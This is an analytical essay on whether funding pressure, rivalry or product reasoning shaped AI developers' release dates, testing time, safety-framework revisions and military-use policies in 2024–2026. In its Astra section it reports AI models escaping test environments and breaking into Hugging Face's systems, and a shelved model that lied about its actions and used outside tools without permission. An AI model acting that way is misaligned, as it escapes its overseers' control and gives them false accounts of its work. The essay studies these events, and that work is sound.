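| May–Jul 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28); OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (about Jul 11) | Anthropic raises $65bn (May 28); Anthropic (Jun 1) and OpenAI (June) confidentially submit draft S-1s |
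| Sep–Oct 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sep 1); OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (by Sep 4), then GPT-6 Sol and Luna (late Sep) | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly (Oct 26) |

The record of Anthropic's model releases and funding rounds in 2025 is complete enough for a small test. The company released models on six dates and closed two rounds. One of the release dates, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell within 14 days of a round. Chance alone would produce at least one such match 65% of the time. If we also count the pledge from Microsoft and Nvidia as a funding event, Claude Opus 4.5 becomes a second match. But more of the year then falls within 14 days of a funding event, and chance would produce two or more matches 44% of the time. Neither count gives any reason to think that Anthropic timed its releases for investors.

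That does not clear the company either, because six release dates are too few. Even if Anthropic had timed three of them for its two funding rounds, the count would not have stood out much, since three or more would match by chance in about one year in eighteen.

Whether OpenAI's model launches count as close to a funding round depends on the length of the window. The company announced GPT-4.1 14 days after its $40 billion round, and o3 two days later. A 13-day window includes neither launch, a 14-day window includes one and a 16-day window includes both. Someone who chose the window after seeing these dates could get whichever result they wanted. Because both launches came after the round, OpenAI is unlikely to have rushed them to secure it, although part of the money was still to come.

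The most striking match in the table is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic launched on the same Thursday it announced its $65 billion round (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). With 12 releases and two funding events a year, a same-day match has about a 6% chance of happening by coincidence in any one year. But a company controls both dates. It can sign with investors and save the news for launch day, or hold a finished model for a few days until the paperwork is done, and neither would affect safety testing. The match is therefore good evidence that Anthropic coordinated the publicity, but poor evidence that it shortened the tests.

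Releases do bunch together. In November 2025, all four developers launched a model within 13 days. Financing probably wasn't the common cause, since Google pays for its models out of its own profits and had no funding round to close. The developers might have been racing each other, working to similar schedules, or trying to launch before the holidays.

Release dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. They also omit the most important fact, how much testing the company would have done without financial pressure. One developer might finish all its tests and launch the day before a funding round, while another skips half its tests and launches in a quiet month. Judged only by dates, the more careful developer would look worse.

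### GPT-4o and Google's conference

Other evidence filled some of this gap for the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, whose date had been public for weeks.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks to meet the company's May launch date. They compressed the tests into a single week. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One of the Post's sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

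The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company could run every planned test in a week, under great strain, and truthfully deny having skipped any. The disagreement is about whether a week was enough. The invitations suggest that OpenAI's managers did not seriously expect the tests to change the date, though any company would plan a party before a product launch.

The evidence favours racing as the motive. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google's conference, and OpenAI did not announce its next funding round until October, almost five months after the launch. OpenAI may still have hoped that a popular model would impress future investors, but a company keen to upstage Google would have wanted the same date even with another year of cash. The Financial Times reported shortened testing at OpenAI again in April 2025, within weeks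 of the $40 billion round. Dates would help much less there, because the funding round and rival launches were both close to the release.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's behaviour in August and September 2026 is evidence in the other direction. On August 2 it announced its next model, Astra, along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version. On August 7 it halted part of the work.

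OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of cybersecurity risk. The top level of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical." A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all of OpenAI's earlier models had been one level lower, but that after testing Astra the company could not rule out "Critical." It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Sam Altman wrote that "we need a little longer to do this safely," according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

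Eleven days later OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had suspended for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest model it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that the company also moved researchers and computing power to safety work, and that its executives would not estimate how long the delay might last. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime."

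OpenAI had reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed for a public offering in June, and by mid-August Anthropic's annualised revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. A company in that position would lose both money and standing by pausing, so a pause is what one would least expect if it were driven mainly by financial pressure or by racing its rivals.

We can roughly estimate what the delay cost OpenAI. The company had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 4 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*), four weeks after the halt. If Astra raised annualised revenue by as much as the jump of nearly $7 billion around GPT-5.6, each month of delay would have cost about $550 million, or about 1% of the $45 billion OpenAI expected to burn that year. OpenAI also limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026,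 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*), which presumably reduced sales further.

The pause is limited evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit, because a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so a month's delay did not threaten to leave it short of money. It had also promised these safeguards in advance, and ignoring its own framework in public would have been embarrassing. Its models had recently escaped from their test environments at least three times, once breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. But a company that cared only about profit could probably have chosen a shorter and quieter pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said some of the new protections went beyond what the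 framework required.

The release came within three days of Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With 20 rival launches a year, about a third of all dates fall within three days of one, so the timing is weak evidence about whether OpenAI hurried at the end.

Three weeks later OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28 that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone but worse in two ways. It was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release. OpenAI confirmed the decision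 the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Cancelling a finished model may have cost OpenAI less than delaying one, even though it seems a bigger sacrifice. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers already had something new to buy, and OpenAI expected its later models to be better still.

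Product reasoning also explains this decision quite well. An assistant that misreports its own work and uses applications without asking is dangerous, but business customers would also complain about it. The Astra halt is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI worried that the model was too good at something. The halt is therefore better evidence of restraint, even though it lasted only a few weeks.

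An ordinary event study would miss both episodes because it counts only released models. Outsiders learned of these two because OpenAI had already announced Astra and a newspaper reported on GPT-6.1. Anthropic's investors learned of a delayed training run from its securities filings. Other companies may have dropped models that outsiders never heard of, so a list of releases probably makes developers look less cautious than they are.

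### Whether a planned offering encourages caution

A company that is about to sell shares may want to rush out a new model, since that makes for a better sales pitch, but it also has more to lose from an accident. American law lets investors sue over important errors or omissions in a registration statement, so a company that hides a serious safety problem before listing takes a large legal risk. If it discloses the problem, the share price may fall or the sale may be delayed.

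Such caution would still be a result of financial pressure, but the pressure would have pushed the company towards safety.

The dates don't support a strong version of this explanation for OpenAI. By July 8, about a month before the Astra halt, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) already cited reports that OpenAI had put off its offering until 2027, so OpenAI was probably not protecting an imminent sale when it stopped work on Astra. The later offering also made its restraint somewhat less costly, because a month's delay matters less to a sale that is still several months away. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman had publicly ruled out a 2026 listing. The reported delay also complicates his statement that safety made it a bad time to go public, since it came before most of that summer's safety news.

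Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 eight weeks before it publicly filed the S-1 for its offering. It may have rushed the launch to impress investors, or it may have finished its tests and seen no reason to wait.

A share offering can explain both haste and caution, so it doesn't predict much by itself. To test the idea, one has to decide in advance what investor-driven caution would look like. It should be strongest for accidents that the public would notice, such as a break-in at another company, and weaker for risks that stay inside the developer. It should also fade once the shares are sold. OpenAI's August measures fit the first prediction only partly. They followed a very public break-in, but they also covered training runs that no customer or investor would have seen.

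## Late, missing and revised safety documents

System cards and safety frameworks are better evidence than release dates of how carefully a company tested a model before launch. When a card comes late or a company loosens its framework, critics often blame commercial pressure. They may be right, but the documents seldom show which kind of pressure it was.

### Late and missing system cards

Four cases from 2025 are well known.

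| Model | Launch | Safety document | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports | Feb 2 | Feb 25 | 23 days | None at launch; the card came out when OpenAI extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25 | Apr 16 | 22 days | The March version was experimental |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Apr 14 | None at launch | – | It was not a frontier model |
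| xAI Grok 4 | Jul 9 | Aug 20 | 42 days | None at launch |

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on how they classified their models. Google called its March version experimental, although paying subscribers could already use it. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful models.

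OpenAI's choice was compatible with its written rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised the day after launching GPT-4.1, commits OpenAI to publishing test results for "major deployments" and lets an internal Safety Advisory Group decide which models the framework covers in unclear cases. A developer with that discretion can avoid publishing a card late by deciding that none is required. When OpenAI announced the revision, it said it would keep publishing findings "with each frontier model release" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It gave deep research as an example, but it had published that card more than three weeks after the first customers got the tool.

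Publishing a card late earns a company nothing by itself. The money comes from launching the model, so financial pressure could explain a late card only if it set a launch date that left too little time to write the card. A rival's launch could also set such a date, and a company focused only on its product might finish the model first and the paperwork later. A late card is about equally likely under all three motives, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

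Google, which pays for its models out of profits, took 22 days to publish. OpenAI, which closed a $40 billion funding round five weeks after publishing the deep research card, took 23. xAI took longest, although it had raised $10 billion about a week before it launched Grok 4. These four cases show no sign that companies publish later when they need money, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

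When the tests took place matters more than when the safety document was published. If the company finished them before launch and only the write-up was late, the public went without some information for a few weeks. If the company ran them after launch, it sold the model without knowing the results. Readers can't tell which happened from the date on the card.

Even a safety document published on time may describe a different model from the one customers are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety document. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved customers through several versions. Meta, which can fund AI from its advertising business, had the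 lowest overall score for this kind of disclosure, so the problem isn't limited to companies that depend on investors.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but was giving testers only days with its new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, gave the same account from the same Financial Times story, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

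Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had saved time. This defense has some merit, because frequent releases make shorter tests hard to avoid, whatever the company's finances. A company that releases one large model a year can spend six months testing it. If it releases twelve a year and tests each for six months, it will have six models in testing at any moment, and each will be half a year old at launch. But frequent releases are not evidence that a few days of testing is enough.

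Some tests are also hard to automate. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. These checks require special data, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run these checks only on older, less capable models. The checks are slow and expensive, so skipping them is consistent with a shortage of either time or money.

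OpenAI had closed its $40 billion round less than two weeks before the story appeared, so it was not about to run out of money. If its testers lacked resources, it was more likely because managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The sources themselves blamed competition, and another year of cash would not have slowed Google or xAI.

In July 2026, some testers were still complaining that they got days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Their costs were also rising. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers' budgets can therefore limit safety testing even when the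 developer is rich.

Outside testers also have a reason not to complain publicly. Developers grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. A tester's complaint about a short deadline is therefore better evidence than another tester's silence.

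If a month's delay costs OpenAI about $550 million, as the Astra estimate suggested, cutting testing by two weeks would be worth roughly $250 million. But a company with ten years of cash would also want that money, so shorter testing doesn't by itself show that a company is under financial pressure.

The length of the final testing period also only partly measures a developer's caution. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. A developer that tests throughout training and spends three days on final checks may be more careful than one that begins testing three weeks before launch.

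### Measuring what companies change

Each model card describes one model, while safety frameworks contain promises about future models, and companies can rewrite those promises before they have to keep them.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them. Seven developers had published at least two versions. From these, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment is a statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether it says it "must" or only "may" do it.

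Zhu sorted the commitments by whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added them. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Microsoft, for example, materially weakened a commitment by promising to discuss improving its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six.

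The next step was to read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu counted a change as announced if a reader would learn from the account that this commitment had changed in this direction, partly announced if the account named the topic but not the direction or substance, and silent if it did neither. Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting" the schedule, so Zhu counted that change as partly announced.

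Zhu calculated two rates, depending on how to treat the changes in the middle:

Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%.

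| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
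| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

xAI has no rate because it never published an account of its changes. That makes the measure a little unfair to companies that try, since a developer can avoid a bad score by explaining nothing.

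Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting all of these as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%, but that would be too generous because some are vague. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict definition, they made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The company's announcement described the definitions as "sharpened," but the new version of this one gives no number and compares progress only with "historical rates."

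The gap almost disappears under the lenient definition, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were about as likely to mention the topic in either case, but they were less likely to state the change clearly when they had loosened a rule.

### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model made the first pass at coding the changes, and Claude models also did the repeat coding that tested its reliability. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote two of the largest revisions in the sample, so coding by people or by another company's model would be a useful check.

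The least reliable step was deciding whether a company had announced a change. Two further Claude models agreed with Zhu's final codes at 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly.

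After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases from an earlier round of coding, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. So the finding that companies fail to spell out most changes is fairly stable, but the share they hide altogether depends heavily on judgment. Counting sections of a document instead of single commitments also lowers the rates, to 49% for strict and 20% for lenient.

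There is also nothing to compare the figures with. Banks or drug companies might leave out just as many changes when they revise their voluntary policies.

### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two ideas from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. People in a large organisation specialise, so nobody sees all the departures from the rules at once. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make and overlook smaller ones that came in with a new structure.

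Inattention could explain why companies often name a theme and omit the details, but not why they are less clear about changes that weaken a document than about changes that strengthen it. An inattentive writer should miss both kinds.

The second idea, decoupling, does predict a difference. John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson described organisations that separate the formal structure they show outsiders from what they do. Such an organisation would advertise a new safety report and say little about a weaker threshold. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better, but doesn't infer intent, because the writers may be proud of the new measures. The near-equal lenient rates are another reason for caution.

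Neither idea requires a shortage of money, since rich companies also have specialists and a reputation to protect. Microsoft has the highest strict rate in the table, although it had no need to please venture capitalists. A silent weakening is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't rely on changelogs, but little evidence of why the company weakened the rule.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's April 2025 revision was about a clause that lets the company respond to rivals by lowering its own safeguards. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires against the same kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and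 stay more protective than the other developer.

The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the safeguards of the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards were rated eight on some scale and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated four, the condition would let OpenAI drop to five.

OpenAI gave four reasons for updating the framework as a whole: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases would need faster tests, more companies were building advanced models, and OpenAI had learned from experience. It attributed the faster releases to technical progress, saying it could now improve models without always training a new one from the start. This reasoning is mostly about products. The exception is the clause about rivals, which OpenAI justified by arguing that another company's carelessness would raise the risk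 in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

Critics disagreed about OpenAI's real motive. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues." Etzioni was objecting to a different change, OpenAI's decision to stop testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example by producing effective propaganda.

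OpenAI dropped its persuasion test but kept its ban on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying. Campaigns and lobbyists are the most obvious market for persuasive AI, so the ban counts against the idea that OpenAI dropped the test to win them as customers. It may still have wanted to save the time and cost of testing. An AI safety researcher outside the company thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

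OpenAI's changelog listed the clause about rivals but, according to Zhu, left out two other changes. The company dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access," leaving only a discretionary provision for outside testing. It also added a footnote saying that if a model is below the framework's High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly criticised the looser treatment of fine-tuned models within a day, so a change that is silent in Zhu's sense can still be noticed.

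Financial pressure explains the footnote more plausibly than it explains the clause about rivals. Distilled models are cheaper to run, companies can sell them in large volumes, and the exemption applies whatever competitors do. But an engineer might also see little point in retesting a weaker copy of a model that had already passed, and the saving would appeal to OpenAI whether or not it was the reason for the exemption.

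The revised framework has also constrained OpenAI. It requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra reached that level.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, contained a stricter promise. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

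Anthropic dropped part of that promise in October 2024. Zhu found that version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures if it could not immediately meet the required standard, and counted this as a silent weakening. In its changelog, Anthropic described the update as more flexible but "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A promise to pause training under some conditions remained until version 2.2.

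Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it planned to do regardless of other developers from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promised to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- It is clearly ahead. Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
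- Its competitors are careful. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection.

The company also added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to set public safety goals and, in some cases, to submit the reports to outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic.

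Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen." One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

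Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a somewhat different personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His main reason was to correct design flaws. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models against attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products enough to have a similar effect. Because the goal was so distant, staff were choosing between desperate attempts to reach it and ordinary gradual improvements.

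Karnofsky wrote that a policy should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain." He argued that rules with large costs and small benefits would provoke a backlash against safety work. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy itself that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities." These are unusually direct admissions that commercial considerations entered the discussion, but they don't establish that Anthropic needed the money.

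The old policy had already imposed some of these costs. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which meant running extra filters and dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Anthropic switched on these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and it could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to avoid the expense.

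Version 3.0, the largest revision, was also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic did not publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked, as it did for version 2.2 and the versions after 3.0. Anthropic's account of the revision ran to about 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under Zhu's strict definition. The removal of the promise to pause was not silent, since Anthropic discussed it at length. One silent change removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

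The timing of the revisions is weak evidence of motive. Version 3.0 came out twelve days after Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, but Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. Later versions came out on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8. Version 3.3 preceded the $65 billion round of May 28 by two days, but a round on almost any date that spring would have fallen close to a revision, since 86% of the days from April 2 to July 8 were within two weeks of one.

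### Whether competition rules out money

Anthropic cited competitors to explain its change, and OpenAI did the same for its most controversial clause. Neither company cited a need for cash. These explanations are weak evidence that competition rather than financial pressure drove the changes, because a company that needed money would probably also prefer to talk about its competitors. Suppose companies motivated by competition cite it nine times in ten, and companies under financial pressure cite it seven times in ten. An observer who started with even odds would move only to nine to seven in favour of competition.

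The terms of the promises are more informative. OpenAI's clause has no effect until a rival acts. Anthropic's strongest promise to delay applies when the company is well ahead of competitors, which is when its model would be easiest to sell. A company desperate for revenue would want to be free to sell while it had the best product. But Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the promise might never cost it any revenue.

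Karnofsky comes close to answering the counterfactual test in an essay, writing that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the field could be relied on to do the same. Different behaviour by rivals might therefore have changed the decision. Another year of cash probably would not have, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and the feared pause might have lasted longer than a year. By that test, version 3.0 looks like the result of racing, combined with a practical judgment that the old rules were badly designed.

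Money is still part of the argument about competition. Anthropic feared that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its researchers might be stuck studying outdated models, which money alone wouldn't fix. Or customers and investors might leave, and the company could no longer pay its researchers. A laboratory with a large endowment and no need for sales would have the first problem but not the second.

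If the second problem worried Anthropic, its dependence on customers and investors helped make the old promise unsustainable, even though it had plenty of cash in February 2026. In that case, ten years of guaranteed funding might have changed the decision, while one year would not have. An internal estimate from before the revision of how a long pause would affect research, sales and fundraising would be much better evidence on this point than either company's published reasons.

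## Usage rules and company principles set against contracts and revenue

Changes to usage policies are easier to connect to money than changes to safety frameworks, because outsiders can often identify a customer the company could serve only after loosening a rule, and sometimes the size of the contract.

### Matching the wording to the money

The investigator starts with the exact old and new wording, preferably from an archived copy of the page, because headlines tend to exaggerate what changed. The investigator then dates the edit, which may have been made well before anyone noticed, finds the nearest contract, tender or revenue announcement, and checks which came first. The last step is to list what else happened around that time, such as a product launch, a change in a rival's policy or a new government.

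The order of events matters. If a company drops a rule before a tender opens, no contract can have required it to. The company may hope to bid, or it may have changed its mind. If it drops the rule while negotiating, the customer may have asked for the change, and the case that money caused it is much stronger. If it drops the rule after signing, it may have sold something its own policy forbade at the time.

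Dates can still mislead, because sales talks often begin long before a public tender. Published sums can also mislead, because defence agreements often state a maximum and the customer may spend far less. Even a close match between a rule change and a contract shows only that the company wanted the business, not that it would have kept the rule if it had had another year's worth of cash.

| Change | Before | After | Nearest commercial events |
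|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jan 10, 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" | Existing work with a Pentagon research agency; $200m agreement 17 months later |
| Meta, Nov 4, 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | Same text, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors | None at the time; headset partnership with a weapons maker in May 2025 |
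| Google, Feb 4, 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Quarterly results the same day; agreement worth up to $200m five months later |
| Anthropic, Jul 2025 | Had declined Saudi money | Would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar | $13bn funding round six weeks later |

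### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI removed the broad ban on "military and warfare" from its usage rules but kept a reworded ban on weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the edit two days after OpenAI made it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of both versions.

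OpenAI's first explanation was that it wanted principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots. The timing gives this some support, because OpenAI opened its store for such chatbots the same day, but a shorter policy could have kept the word "military." The second explanation was about the removal of that word. A spokesperson quoted in Verdict said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this.

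So the military work came before the rule change, but it probably earned OpenAI very little, which makes the order less suspicious. OpenAI was contributing its technology to a DARPA competition to find and repair software flaws.

OpenAI later made larger deals. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI for prototypes, including some for "warfighting." On a plain reading, the old policy would have ruled that work out, so OpenAI had to drop the ban before it could take the contract. But the contract came 17 months after the ban was dropped, so it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the ban to get it. According to its notice, the Pentagon also committed only about $2 million at signing, and the full amount would have been about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at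 the time.

Investor pressure is another possibility. Two of the experts who spoke to The Intercept pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. No public document shows that Microsoft asked for the change. OpenAI most likely wanted to be able to sell to governments, as most software companies do, and that counts as product reasoning.

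### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta lets other companies download and run its Llama models under an acceptable use policy that prohibits military and warfare uses. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use the models. It left the prohibition in the policy, so someone who compared only successive versions of the policy would have missed the change.

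Meta's stated reason was that America and its allies benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, become the world's standard. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta's ban on military use hadn't stopped them but still officially applied to the American military, which was awkward for the company. The announcement also came the day before a presidential election, when appearing patriotic would have helped Meta whoever won.

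The financial explanation is weak here. Meta charged the agencies nothing for Llama and had just reported a quarterly profit of nearly $16 billion. It may have hoped for defence business later, and in May 2025 it announced that it would build military headsets with Anduril. But with that much profit, it did not need the work, and another year of cash would not have changed its decision.

### Google's weapons pledge

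Google wrote its pledge in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google also chose not to renew the Maven contract. Later that year it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. Google therefore seems to have lost business at first because of the pledge. By December 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google had accepted a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies.

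In February 2025, Google removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the old text from screenshots. The replacement text, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), describes how Google will oversee its AI but doesn't rule out any particular use.

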